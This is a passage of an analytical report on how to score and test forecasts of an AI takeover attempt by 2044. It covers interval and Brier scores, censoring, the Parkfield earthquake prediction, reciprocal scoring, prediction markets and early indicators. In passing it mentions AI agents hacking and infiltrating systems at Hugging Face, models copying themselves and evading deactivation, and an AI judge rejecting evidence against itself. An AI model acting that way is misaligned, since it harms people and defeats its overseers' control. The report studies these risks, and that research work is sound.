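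Hinton's interval runs from year 5 to year 20. A cut-off at year 10 shortens it to years 5 to 10, which gives him a penalty of 1.25 years. If the sceptic assigns little probability to the years before 2029, both quartiles lie after 2044, so the same cut-off reduces the sceptic's interval to a single date, year 10.

| Cut-off | Outcome | Hinton | The sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Attempt in year 4 | 2.25 | 6 |
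| Year 10 | Attempt in year 8 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Year 10 | No attempt | 1.25 | 0 |
| Year 20 | Attempt in year 8 | 3.75 | 12 |
| Year 20 | Attempt in year 17 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Year 20 | No attempt | 3.75 | 0 |

The score penalizes a wide window. By 2044, Hinton's fifteen-year window will have given him a penalty of 3.75, even if an attempt falls inside it. A forecast of "years 7 to 10" would receive a penalty of only 0.75 for an attempt in year 8.

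The sceptic gets a better score than Hinton if the attempt comes after August 2040, even when Hinton's interval contains the date and the sceptic's does not. The interval score measures errors in years and also penalises width. If the attempt comes in May 2041, the sceptic's forecast of "after 2044" misses by only three years, and Hinton's penalty for width, a quarter of his interval's length, is larger than that.

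Reading (c) also tests Hinton's forecast against more evidence, because it counts the years before 2029. It gives only a 25% chance that no attempt will have happened by May 2044. If the sceptic gives those early years no chance of an attempt, then having none by May 2044 favours the sceptic by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 under reading (a). Having none by May 2029, before the window opens, would already favour the sceptic by 1.33 to 1.

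### When observation stops for a reason

Stopping observation on a date everybody agreed in advance does no harm. Problems arise when observation stops for a reason related to the risk of takeover. The scores of Jonkers and colleagues assume that, given what forecasters can see, the time when observation stops is independent of when the event would have come.

The paper's example is kidney injury in intensive care, where observation stops when a patient leaves the unit or dies. Very ill patients may be more likely both to die early and to suffer kidney injury. If the records don't capture how ill they are, the assumption fails. The true forecast may then not have the best expected score, and in general nobody can tell from the data how large the distortion is.

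A halt to AI development could seriously violate the assumption, because governments would be most likely to order one when AI looked dangerous. Suppose a forecast applies only while development continues, so scoring stops if there is a halt, and that AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If development continues, dangerous AI has an 80% chance of attempting a takeover between 2034 and 2044, and safe AI has none, so the overall chance without a halt is 40%.

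Now imagine 1,000 such worlds. In 2034 governments halt development in three-quarters of the dangerous ones and in none of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous AI | Safe AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds at the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Halted in 2034 | 375 | 0 | 375 |
| Watched until 2044 | 125 | 500 | 625 |
| Attempts | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Attempts occur in 100 of the 625 worlds that scorers can watch to the end, or 16%. A forecaster therefore gets the best censored score by answering 16%, although the correct answer is 40%. If the 375 halts had occurred at random across worlds, 250 of the remaining 625 would have had an attempt, and the best-scoring answer would still be 40%.

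The same doubt applies to the law that takes effect in May 2036. If legislators pass it because AI systems have started to look dangerous, the seven preceding years without a takeover will make Hinton's forecast look worse than it was.

A takeover would be a more extreme case because it could end the scoring when it happens. The surviving records would then contain only quiet years and failed attempts, and only survivors could receive a score.

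No scoring rule can fix this afterwards, but a well-written question can avoid some of it. The model wording has no condition, so a halt doesn't end the window, and forecasters have to allow for one. If Hinton and the sceptic would rather forecast a world without a halt, they can make a halt a separate outcome. The question then has three possible answers: an attempt comes first, a halt comes first, or neither comes by 2044. Scorers can observe a halt as easily as an attempt, so a halt doesn't leave the outcome unknown. The score then tests what the forecasters expected to happen, including government action.

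### The Parkfield earthquake

A famous earthquake forecast for Parkfield, a small community on the San Andreas fault in California, expired before the earthquake came. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) drew a straight line through these dates and extended it to the next earthquake. This gave a date of January 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years on either side. They concluded that the earthquake should come before 1993.

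To get such a narrow interval, they left out the 1934 earthquake, which had come about a decade too early for the pattern. They justified this with a model in which stress on the fault builds up at a steady rate until it reaches a limit and the fault has to slip. Under this model, something might trigger an earthquake early, but none could come late.

The US Geological Survey (USGS), where both of them worked, announced that national and state review panels had accepted the forecast. USGS's *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985) put the earthquake's magnitude at 5.5 to 6 and its probability between 1985 and 1993 at "over 90 percent". Scientists then covered the area with instruments. In October 1992 a smaller earthquake set off the highest alert, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. The expected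 earthquake did not come, and the window closed at the end of that year.

In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, Jackson compares the forecast with a simple rival, under which earthquakes strike Parkfield at random once every 22 years on average. The chance of at least one earthquake in ten years is 37% under the rival and 95% under the forecast, so an earthquake in the window would have favoured the forecast by only 2.6 to 1 (0.95/0.37). The chance of no earthquake is 63% under the rival and 5% under the forecast, so a window without one favours the rival by almost 13 to 1. That seems to be stronger evidence than Jackson allows when he says that only weak conclusions follow from a failure.

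His ten years begin in 1983, before the forecast existed. If we count only from April 1985 and take the official probability as 90%, the ratio is still about 7 to 1. Unlike Hinton, the Parkfield forecasters were nearly certain, so a window without an earthquake counted heavily against them.

They could also have followed the evidence as it built up. Suppose we treat the forecast as a bell curve centered on January 1988, count from April 1985, and compare it with the random rival at the start of each year. With no earthquake, the evidence favors the rival by about 1.5 to 1 in 1988, 3 to 1 in 1990 and 20 to 1 in 1993. So by 1990, three years before the deadline, the evidence already counted somewhat against the forecast.

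Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objects to the deadline. The forecast's 95% interval was two-sided, but people already knew in 1985 that the earthquake had not come in 1983 or 1984. He thinks a one-sided interval, which ended in October 1991, would have been more appropriate. His larger complaint is that the forecast ignored less contrived explanations of the same earthquakes, such as any that did not exclude the 1934 earthquake.

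In 1994, USGS published *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, a review of the Parkfield forecast by an appointed working group. The group found the forecast's model too simple and concluded that the forecasters should have included the chance that its assumptions were wrong, which would have widened the window. The group still considered Parkfield the best place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake with instruments. It put the chance of one there at about 10% a year and recommended continuing the project.

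The earthquake, a magnitude 6, came on 28 September 2004, almost twelve years after the window closed. According to CISN, California's seismic monitoring network, it had no foreshocks, whereas the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5 foreshock. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, conclude from the lack of obvious warning signs that reliable short-term prediction is still not achievable.

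Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, reject the claim that the 1985 forecast was right but early. They argue that the earthquake was late and differed in character from the predicted one, that a simple rival model also led people to expect it, and that the prediction was too vague in several ways. They also warn that later versions of the model behind the prediction have more adjustable parts, which makes them harder to prove wrong.

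If scoring stops at the end of 1992, an earthquake in 2004 counts the same as one that never comes. Likewise, if the first takeover attempt came in 2056, the score under reading (a) would stay at 1.9 to 1 in the sceptic's favour, even though many people would feel that Hinton had been right. To get credit for a late attempt, Hinton would have to say now how much of his other 50% belongs to "later" and how much to "never".

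The working group's estimate of 10% a year did better than the original forecast. It implied a 29% chance that Parkfield would still not have had the expected earthquake by September 2004, so the date was not very surprising. But counting from the start of 1993, the outcome favored this estimate by only about 1.1 to 1 over a model of random earthquakes averaging one every 22 years. Almost twelve years of data, including an earthquake, were barely enough to distinguish the two rates.

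## Scoring when a takeover might leave no one to keep score

Seismologists were still monitoring Parkfield when the 1985 forecast expired and when the earthquake finally came. After a takeover, there may be nobody able to score the forecasts, or nobody who cares about the scores. A forecaster who foresees this has a reason to report a lower probability than she believes.

### Why 0% becomes the best forecast

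Suppose a scorer promises to publish Brier scores in May 2044, but a takeover would prevent it. A forecaster who gives takeover a probability of x will receive either x² or no score. Lower scores are better, so she does best to report 0%, whatever she believes. The logarithmic score has the same problem, because the only score she can receive is −ln(1 − x), which is also lowest at x = 0.

Perhaps a takeover would spare some scorers. Let p be the probability of takeover that she believes. Let r now stand for the probability that, after a takeover, somebody scores her forecast and she still cares about the result. The Brier score she expects is

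pr(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is lowest when

x = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If she believes a takeover has a 50% chance and r is 0.1, her best report is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The formula gives the probability of a takeover given that somebody scores the forecast, so every strictly proper scoring rule leads to the same report.

| Belief | Best report if r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
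| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 0% |

If everyone agreed on r, the scorer could cancel the distortion by dividing any score given after a takeover by r. Chen and colleagues use the same correction to restore honest forecasting in decision markets. But nobody has a good way to estimate r, and if the scorer uses 0.2 while the forecaster expects 0.1, a forecaster who believes 50% will still report 33%. If r is zero, no score is given after a takeover, so there is nothing to adjust.

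The distortion is worse if survivors fail to notice a takeover. Suppose they recognise one takeover in ten and record the others as "no takeover". A forecaster who believes a takeover is 50% likely then gets the best expected score by reporting 5%, the chance that the record will show one.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) showed that a real forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, had the opposite problem and gave too little weight to some "no" outcomes. In the paper's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen, the question stays open for a year. The forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%, for those two weeks.

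Sempere and Lawsen also quote a leading forecaster on another site, CSET-Foretell, who expected to gain a lot of points if a certain question resolved positively. The question could resolve negatively only in about five years, when the forecaster would probably no longer care. So an outcome can go effectively unscored even when everybody survives.

### Which forecasts this affects

On the ladder of events, r is close to 1 for an unauthorised act or a failed takeover attempt, because people can still keep score afterwards. It is zero for human extinction and somewhere in between for a takeover that leaves people alive.

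Hinton's Newsnight forecast is about takeover attempts, but an attempt could succeed and may then leave nobody to score the forecast. Suppose he gives an attempt in the window a 50% chance and a takeover a 20% chance, the top of his range from 2025, and that one takeover in ten leaves someone to score the forecast. The chance of an attempt that somebody scores is then 32%, made up of 30% for failed attempts and 2% for takeovers. Adding the 50% chance of no attempt gives an 82% chance that the forecast is scored at all. His best report for an attempt therefore falls from 50% to 32/82, or 39%, and his best report for a takeover falls from 20% to 2/82, or 2.4%.

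The scorer can therefore use ordinary methods for attempts, with some caution. The chance that an attempt succeeds needs another method.

### What survivors can't learn from their records

If there are ten takeover attempts, and any success would end all record-keeping, anyone still keeping records afterwards will find ten failures. This is true whether each attempt had a 1% or a 30% chance of success, even though record-keepers would remain in about 904 out of 1,000 such worlds at 1% and only about 28 at 30%.

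Someone who considered both possibilities beforehand might argue that her survival favours the 1% figure by 904 to 28, or about 32 to 1. A critic would reply that she could not have observed herself failing to survive. Philosophers still disagree about such arguments.

How each takeover attempt failed is more useful to know than how many failed. If monitoring software stopped all ten attempts within minutes, the danger was probably small. But if several failed only because the AI system made a careless mistake, an eleventh might succeed. Survivors can tell these cases apart without settling the philosophical question.

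### Bets paid in advance

A bet on a takeover can work even if no one is left to score it, as long as the person betting that it will happen gets the money beforehand. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan published the terms of such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human values has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world does not count as ended while biological humans still live on the Earth's surface.

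To find a fair repayment, suppose a believer gives takeover a 50% chance over 20 years. At 4% interest, $100 grows to $219 in that time, so suppose she values $100 today as much as a certain $219 in 20 years. She will have to repay only if there is no takeover. If the repayment is R, she breaks even when

0.5 × R = $219

R = $438

The general formula for a loan of $100 over T years, at interest rate i, is

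R = $100 × (1 + i)^T / (1 − p)

Someone who gives takeover only a 5% chance and values money the same way breaks even at $231, so both sides should welcome any repayment between $231 and $438. The highest repayment the believer would accept also reveals her probability.

Assuming 2% interest above inflation, the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet breaks even at about a 35% probability that AI will end the world by 2030. The terms favour Yudkowsky if he thinks the probability is higher, and Caplan if he thinks it is lower.

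This result fails if the bettors can use a bank, because a takeover would make ordinary debts and savings worthless too. If the believer can borrow $100 at 4%, she will owe the bank only $219 if there is no takeover, so she has no reason to promise anyone $438. A sceptic with a savings account at 4% should accept anything above $219, since a takeover would wipe out the account as well. If both can use a bank on these terms, the bet becomes an ordinary loan, and we can't infer from its price how likely either of them thinks a takeover is.

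Poor credit can also be mistaken for fear of AI. A person whose bank charges 10% would owe it $673 after 20 years, so she might accept the $438 deal even if she thought a takeover was impossible.

The lender also has to trust the borrower for two decades. Hinton, for example, was born in 1947 and would be 96 when his window closes. If the sceptic thought there was a one in five chance that the borrower would never pay, the lowest acceptable repayment would rise from $231 to $288. The borrower could offer security, such as a house, but she would then have to keep property she might prefer to sell so that she could spend the money before the takeover she expects. The $100 is also useful to her only if she spends it by then.

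Paying in advance solves the problem that no one may be left to keep score, but it works best between two people who trust each other and can't easily borrow elsewhere. A bet for a small sum, like Caplan's, is mainly a public statement of disagreement.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues developed for questions that nobody can resolve, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. It works as follows:

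1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records.
2. They divide these people into two teams that can't communicate.
3. The members of each team research the question and discuss it, and each submits a forecast.
4. The organisers calculate each team's median forecast.
5. They compare each forecaster with the other team's median. The smaller the squared difference, the larger the prize.

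The organisers could score forecasts of a takeover by 2044 in this way within a week.

The incentive to be honest is indirect. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Agreeing on any of these could win. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and everybody expects hard work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million can win.

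People who have worked hard on the question of takeover still disagree. If Hinton joined one team and expected the other team's median to be 1%, he would score best by reporting 1%, and his own estimate of 50% would go unrecorded. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with excellent records have little reason to expect bias from one another. Hinton might accept that about most subjects and still think the forecasters were wrong about AI.

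Private information raises a similar difficulty. To score well, a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't should ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because someone on a large team is more likely to find any given fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This works for an obscure article in a foreign language but not for an incident an AI company has kept secret, because all 50 outsiders will miss it for the same reason.

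### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten ordinary questions, such as the price of oil and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India on 30 June. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for the best Brier scores, and another competed to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

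| Group | Median error, best guesses | Median error, whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

These are standardised errors, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring on people's best guesses, but somewhat worse when the researchers also counted the low and high values that people gave for each quantity. Both methods clearly beat the control.

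This is good evidence that people make an effort when their target is other people's forecasts. However, the superforecasters in this study were competing to predict the real outcomes, although the reciprocal group was told that the superforecasters were trying to match one another. The reciprocal group was therefore predicting forecasts that were themselves aimed at real outcomes, and nobody can set up such a target for takeover.

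The other test, in the summer of 2020, came closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted US deaths from Covid-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in nearly the same order by how many lives each would save. The rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the United States had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September 2021. Other forecasts for 2020 were similar, so reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error, but it didn't prevent it.

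In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated that the difference averaged only about 15%. Their most common reason was that their own team's median, even if wrong, seemed a good guide to the other team's.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses the last forecast in place of the actual outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.

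The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money by moving the market towards the final forecast. Suppose the previous forecast was y, a forecaster changes it to x, and the last forecast is z. Her payment is

z ln(x/y) + (1 − z) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

A forecaster's score is how much she would improve on the previous forecaster's logarithmic score, on average, if the last forecast, z, were the true probability. Suppose the market stands at 5% and Hinton moves it to 50%. He gains 0.54 if the last forecast is 40% and loses 0.49 if it is 5%.

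The last forecaster has seen everybody else's forecast and has information of her own, so her forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. The flat fee prevents people from profiting by exaggerating their forecasts just before the end. Two confident forecasts that agree pay more than two uncertain ones that agree, so without the fee, somebody could profit by exaggerating and pulling the last forecaster towards certainty. If enough people with new information forecast in between, the exaggeration has too little effect to be worthwhile.

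Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof needs several assumptions:

- All forecasters are perfectly rational, care only about their average winnings, and know this about one another.
- They would all give the same probability if they had the same information.
- Their pieces of information are independent of one another once we know whether the event happens.
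- Different pieces of information lead to different forecasts, so that others can work out what each forecaster knew.
- Every forecaster's information is worth at least some minimum amount, and none of it is close to conclusive.

The assumption that forecasters share a starting point fits takeover forecasts badly. Hinton and a sceptic could read the same reports and still disagree, because they began with different views of how AI systems will behave. Independence is also doubtful, since most forecasters learn about AI from the same few incidents and companies.

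The market also has other equilibria, such as one in which everyone repeats the opening forecast. They would all earn nothing, but nobody could earn more by changing only their own forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible because the honest equilibrium pays more. They left experiments with real forecasters to later work.

### Paying for evidence

Neither method is much use to a forecaster with inside knowledge of an AI company if nobody else can check what she knows. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose paying people for evidence as well as forecasts. The payment is larger when the market is more uncertain. Someone who submits good evidence and leaves the forecast unchanged can't lose money.

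The market can also resolve from this evidence. Once it has collected a set number of pieces, it counts the share that supports each answer and then draws an answer at random, favouring the one with more support. With two answers, the chance of drawing the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/h))

where a and b are the shares of evidence that support the two answers, and the organisers choose h. A large h protects the market from people who withhold evidence. If h is 1, a person who holds 1% of the evidence can change the chance of either answer by at most half a percentage point by hiding it. But even if every piece of evidence supports the same answer, the market then has only a 73% chance of choosing it. If h is 0.1, that chance is almost 100%, but hiding the same evidence could change the odds by up to five points.

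Traders are therefore forecasting the outcome of the draw, not whether a takeover will happen. Hossain and colleagues point out that the organisers can ignore the draw and study the evidence itself. For takeover forecasts, this is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because a collection of checked reports on AI incidents would be valuable even to someone who distrusted the market's price.

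The counting works better for their main example, which is deciding which of two language models is better at a task. People submit test questions, and each model gets each question right or wrong. It is much harder to say whether a report of a break-in supports "takeover by 2044", and 70 supporting reports out of 100 would not mean a 70% chance.

Hossain and colleagues would let a language model decide which evidence to accept, and let traders stake money to challenge its decisions. They acknowledge that the model is a single point of failure. It would also have a conflict of interest when judging takeover forecasts, since an AI system planning a takeover could reject the evidence against itself.

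### Rewarding a shared error

Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets can both reward people for making the same mistake. Suppose the true chance of takeover is 20% and everyone else believes 1%. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who reports 1% gets a perfect score, while one who reports 20% receives a penalty of 0.19², or 0.036. The second forecaster never gets credit for being right, because the score doesn't depend on the outcome.

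Even the wording of a question can produce a shared error. In a survey of the public from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk fell about a million-fold when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. When readers discussed this in the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experienced forecasters were probably less vulnerable to it. If they are vulnerable at all, two teams that answer in percentages could give similar estimates that are both much too high.

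Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that teams can agree and still be wrong, perhaps because they share misconceptions. They call reciprocal scoring a silver standard, below the gold standard of real outcomes. They would trust it only where it has been shown to work, for instance by predicting things people can later check.

One proposal is for forecasters to answer each long-range question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's forecast. Repeating this over several years would show how quickly the link between the two kinds of accuracy weakens. The hypothesis in 2022 was that forecasts of other people's views would hold up better over long periods, because forecasters get feedback on them almost at once.

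They also propose rewarding explanations. Each team tries to persuade the other to change its forecasts on questions that will resolve, and earns credit only if the changes improve accuracy. A team would lose points for a persuasive but mistaken argument.

These replies would catch forecasters who share a general bias, such as too much caution about fast change, but not a mistake that applied only to takeover, because no earlier question would reveal it. Karger and colleagues also state in their 2022 report that the method fails if forecasters already know what the other team will probably think. The tournament has since published its median forecasts of extinction, so anyone can now look up roughly what a team of superforecasters would say.

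### Are people who predict others well better judges of risk?

The tournament also tested how well participants could predict one another's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

This could be evidence that the risk is low. Predicting other people's forecasts requires understanding their arguments, and someone who understands more arguments may judge the risk better. Good forecasters may also simply be good at both tasks.

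But the same pattern could appear without any such skill. Suppose all participants assume that others think as they do, and the group's median is 1%. A participant who estimates 1% will predict the median exactly, and one who estimates 30% will miss it by 29 percentage points. The people with low estimates will look more perceptive, even if nobody knows anything about the risk. If the group's median had been 30%, the people with high estimates would have looked better.

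It therefore matters who was in the group. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas. Different experts might have produced a different median, and perhaps different people would have seemed good at predicting it.

The 2021 experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it didn't test whether the people who predict others best know the most about extinction.

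The institute plans to check whether people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on questions that resolve sooner, including some for 2030 and 2050. A strong correlation would be a reason to give the lower estimates more weight, though it would be weaker evidence than a record of correct takeover forecasts, which nobody can have.

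## Choosing early indicators

Hinton and the sceptic don't have to wait until 2044 if they also disagree about what will happen before then. An indicator is an observable event that should change the probability of a later one. For example, dark clouds at noon are an indicator of rain in the afternoon.

A good indicator resolves soon, and people with rival views assign it clearly different probabilities. If Hinton and the sceptic both expect AI to write better software next year, better software won't favour either of them. Each side also has to write down beforehand how each result would change its forecast, since afterwards anyone can claim to have expected it.

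The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz says he made only minor updates because he had already made major ones, which is hard to check without an earlier number from him. He does give one for Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so readers can see that the finding should have raised Greenblatt's estimate.

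### The arithmetic of an indicator

Suppose an indicator has a 60% chance of occurring under the worried view and a 20% chance under the sceptical view. If the indicator occurs, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3 to 1 in favour of the worried view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 80/40, or 2 to 1 in favour of the sceptical view. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should give the worried view a probability of 75% if the indicator occurs and 33% if it doesn't.

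A single forecaster's numbers also have to fit together. Suppose she gives a takeover attempt a 50% chance and some indicator a 40% chance. She says she would raise her forecast of an attempt to 80% if the indicator occurred and lower it to 30% if it didn't. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, has to equal her present forecast:

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 32% + 18% = 50%

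If she had said 80% and 45%, the weighted average would be 59%, and she would have to change one of her numbers. A forecaster who expects to become more worried whatever happens should already be more worried.

The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to raise their forecast. Someone who gives a takeover attempt a 5% chance can't also think an indicator is more than 10% likely to raise that forecast to 50%, because 10% × 50% already accounts for the full 5%.

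We can also measure how much the forecaster expects to learn. If she believes p, the logarithmic score she expects is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A forecaster who gives a takeover attempt a 50% chance has an expected logarithmic score of 0.693, where lower is better. After the indicator resolves, her expected score will be 0.500 if her forecast has risen to 80% and 0.611 if it has fallen to 30%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.567, so the indicator improves her expected score by 0.126. Knowing for certain whether an attempt would happen would improve it by the full 0.693, so the indicator provides 18% of the value of certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the improvement the value of information and has used this percentage to rank indicators of catastrophe from AI.

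### Two groups look for a test

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents look together for evidence that would settle their dispute. The institute recruited 22 people for it in April and May 2023. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

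A group of sceptics and a group of concerned forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

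The participants also proposed events that might change their minds by 2030. They estimated each event's probability and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers worked out the chance of catastrophe if it didn't happen. The table shows group medians, which come from different people, so the chances with and without the event need not average exactly to the overall chance.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Concerned forecast of catastrophe, if yes / if no | Sceptics' forecast of catastrophe, if yes / if no |
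|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy its own AI system, which cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
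| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The researchers expected the question about METR to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. No other question they examined did much better.

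A "yes" would mainly settle a dispute about what AI can do, even though it would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1. The concerned group's forecast would stay at about 25% and the sceptics' would rise only to 1%, since the sceptics would still doubt that such AI would kill everyone. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group put it at 88%. They disagreed more about whether such AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

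Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This is a poor indicator for anyone else, because it depends on somebody else finding the evidence first. The two groups' top five questions had nothing else in common. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a LessWrong essay, suggests a reason: people who disagree often see the world differently, so a shared list of questions may miss what matters to each of them.

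With so few people, the exact numbers are also unreliable. The concerned group answered two almost identically worded versions of the METR question, and its median was 40% after about ten minutes' thought and 25% after about an hour.

### Asking experts for branches

For the institute's other study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each person to name plausible events that would greatly change their own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One event could then branch into others, which gives the method its name. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were.

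The most informative question was whether AI will cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffectual. It was 6.3% as informative as knowing the final outcome. The most informative question for 2030, at 3.6%, was whether there will be "administrative disempowerment", such as AI systems in one country freezing the assets of at least 1% of its people for over a year. The question of whether developers will have to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI by 2050 scored 1.6%.

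Of ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, included for comparison, the best scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. The questions on forecasting sites are therefore probably the wrong ones for this purpose, although the interview questions' average score was also small.

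These percentages measure how much one forecaster would learn from a question, not how much disagreement it would remove. All eight judges were also fairly sceptical. They preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts were more interested in whether researchers had aligned AI.

Both studies are about extinction or collapse by 2100. Hinton's forecast is about a takeover attempt by 2044, which is sooner and much closer to what AI agents already do. The next two years should therefore provide more evidence about his forecast than the 5% figure suggests.

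### Have any of these indicators resolved?

The leading-indicator questions have deadlines in 2030 or later, so none can have resolved "no" yet. None appears to have officially resolved "yes" by December 2026 either. Four of the best are open to anyone in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series that runs until 2100.

The questions about disabling an AI system have come closest to resolving yes. The version for 2050 counts hacking and infiltrating key systems as power-seeking, and OpenAI's agents did both at Hugging Face in July 2026. But it also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and was still available afterwards to help the investigators analyse it, so OpenAI evidently didn't destroy that model. The answer might be different if stopping a single run counted as disabling an AI system. The question therefore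 needs wording as careful as the takeover forecast's.

### Candidates in late 2026

A takeover attempt requires an AI system that is able and inclined to make one, and safeguards too weak to prevent it. Most indicators track only some of these conditions.

| Candidate | What it mainly tracks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Capability | Whether AI would use its abilities against people |
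| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Capability | Abilities that a model hides |
| Incident records | Inclination and weak safeguards together | Incidents that nobody looked for |
| Outside reviews of developers' risk reports | All three, through the reviewer's judgement | Evidence that the developer withholds |

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks that an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may take more or less time, and it may not be able to do everything a person can do in two hours.

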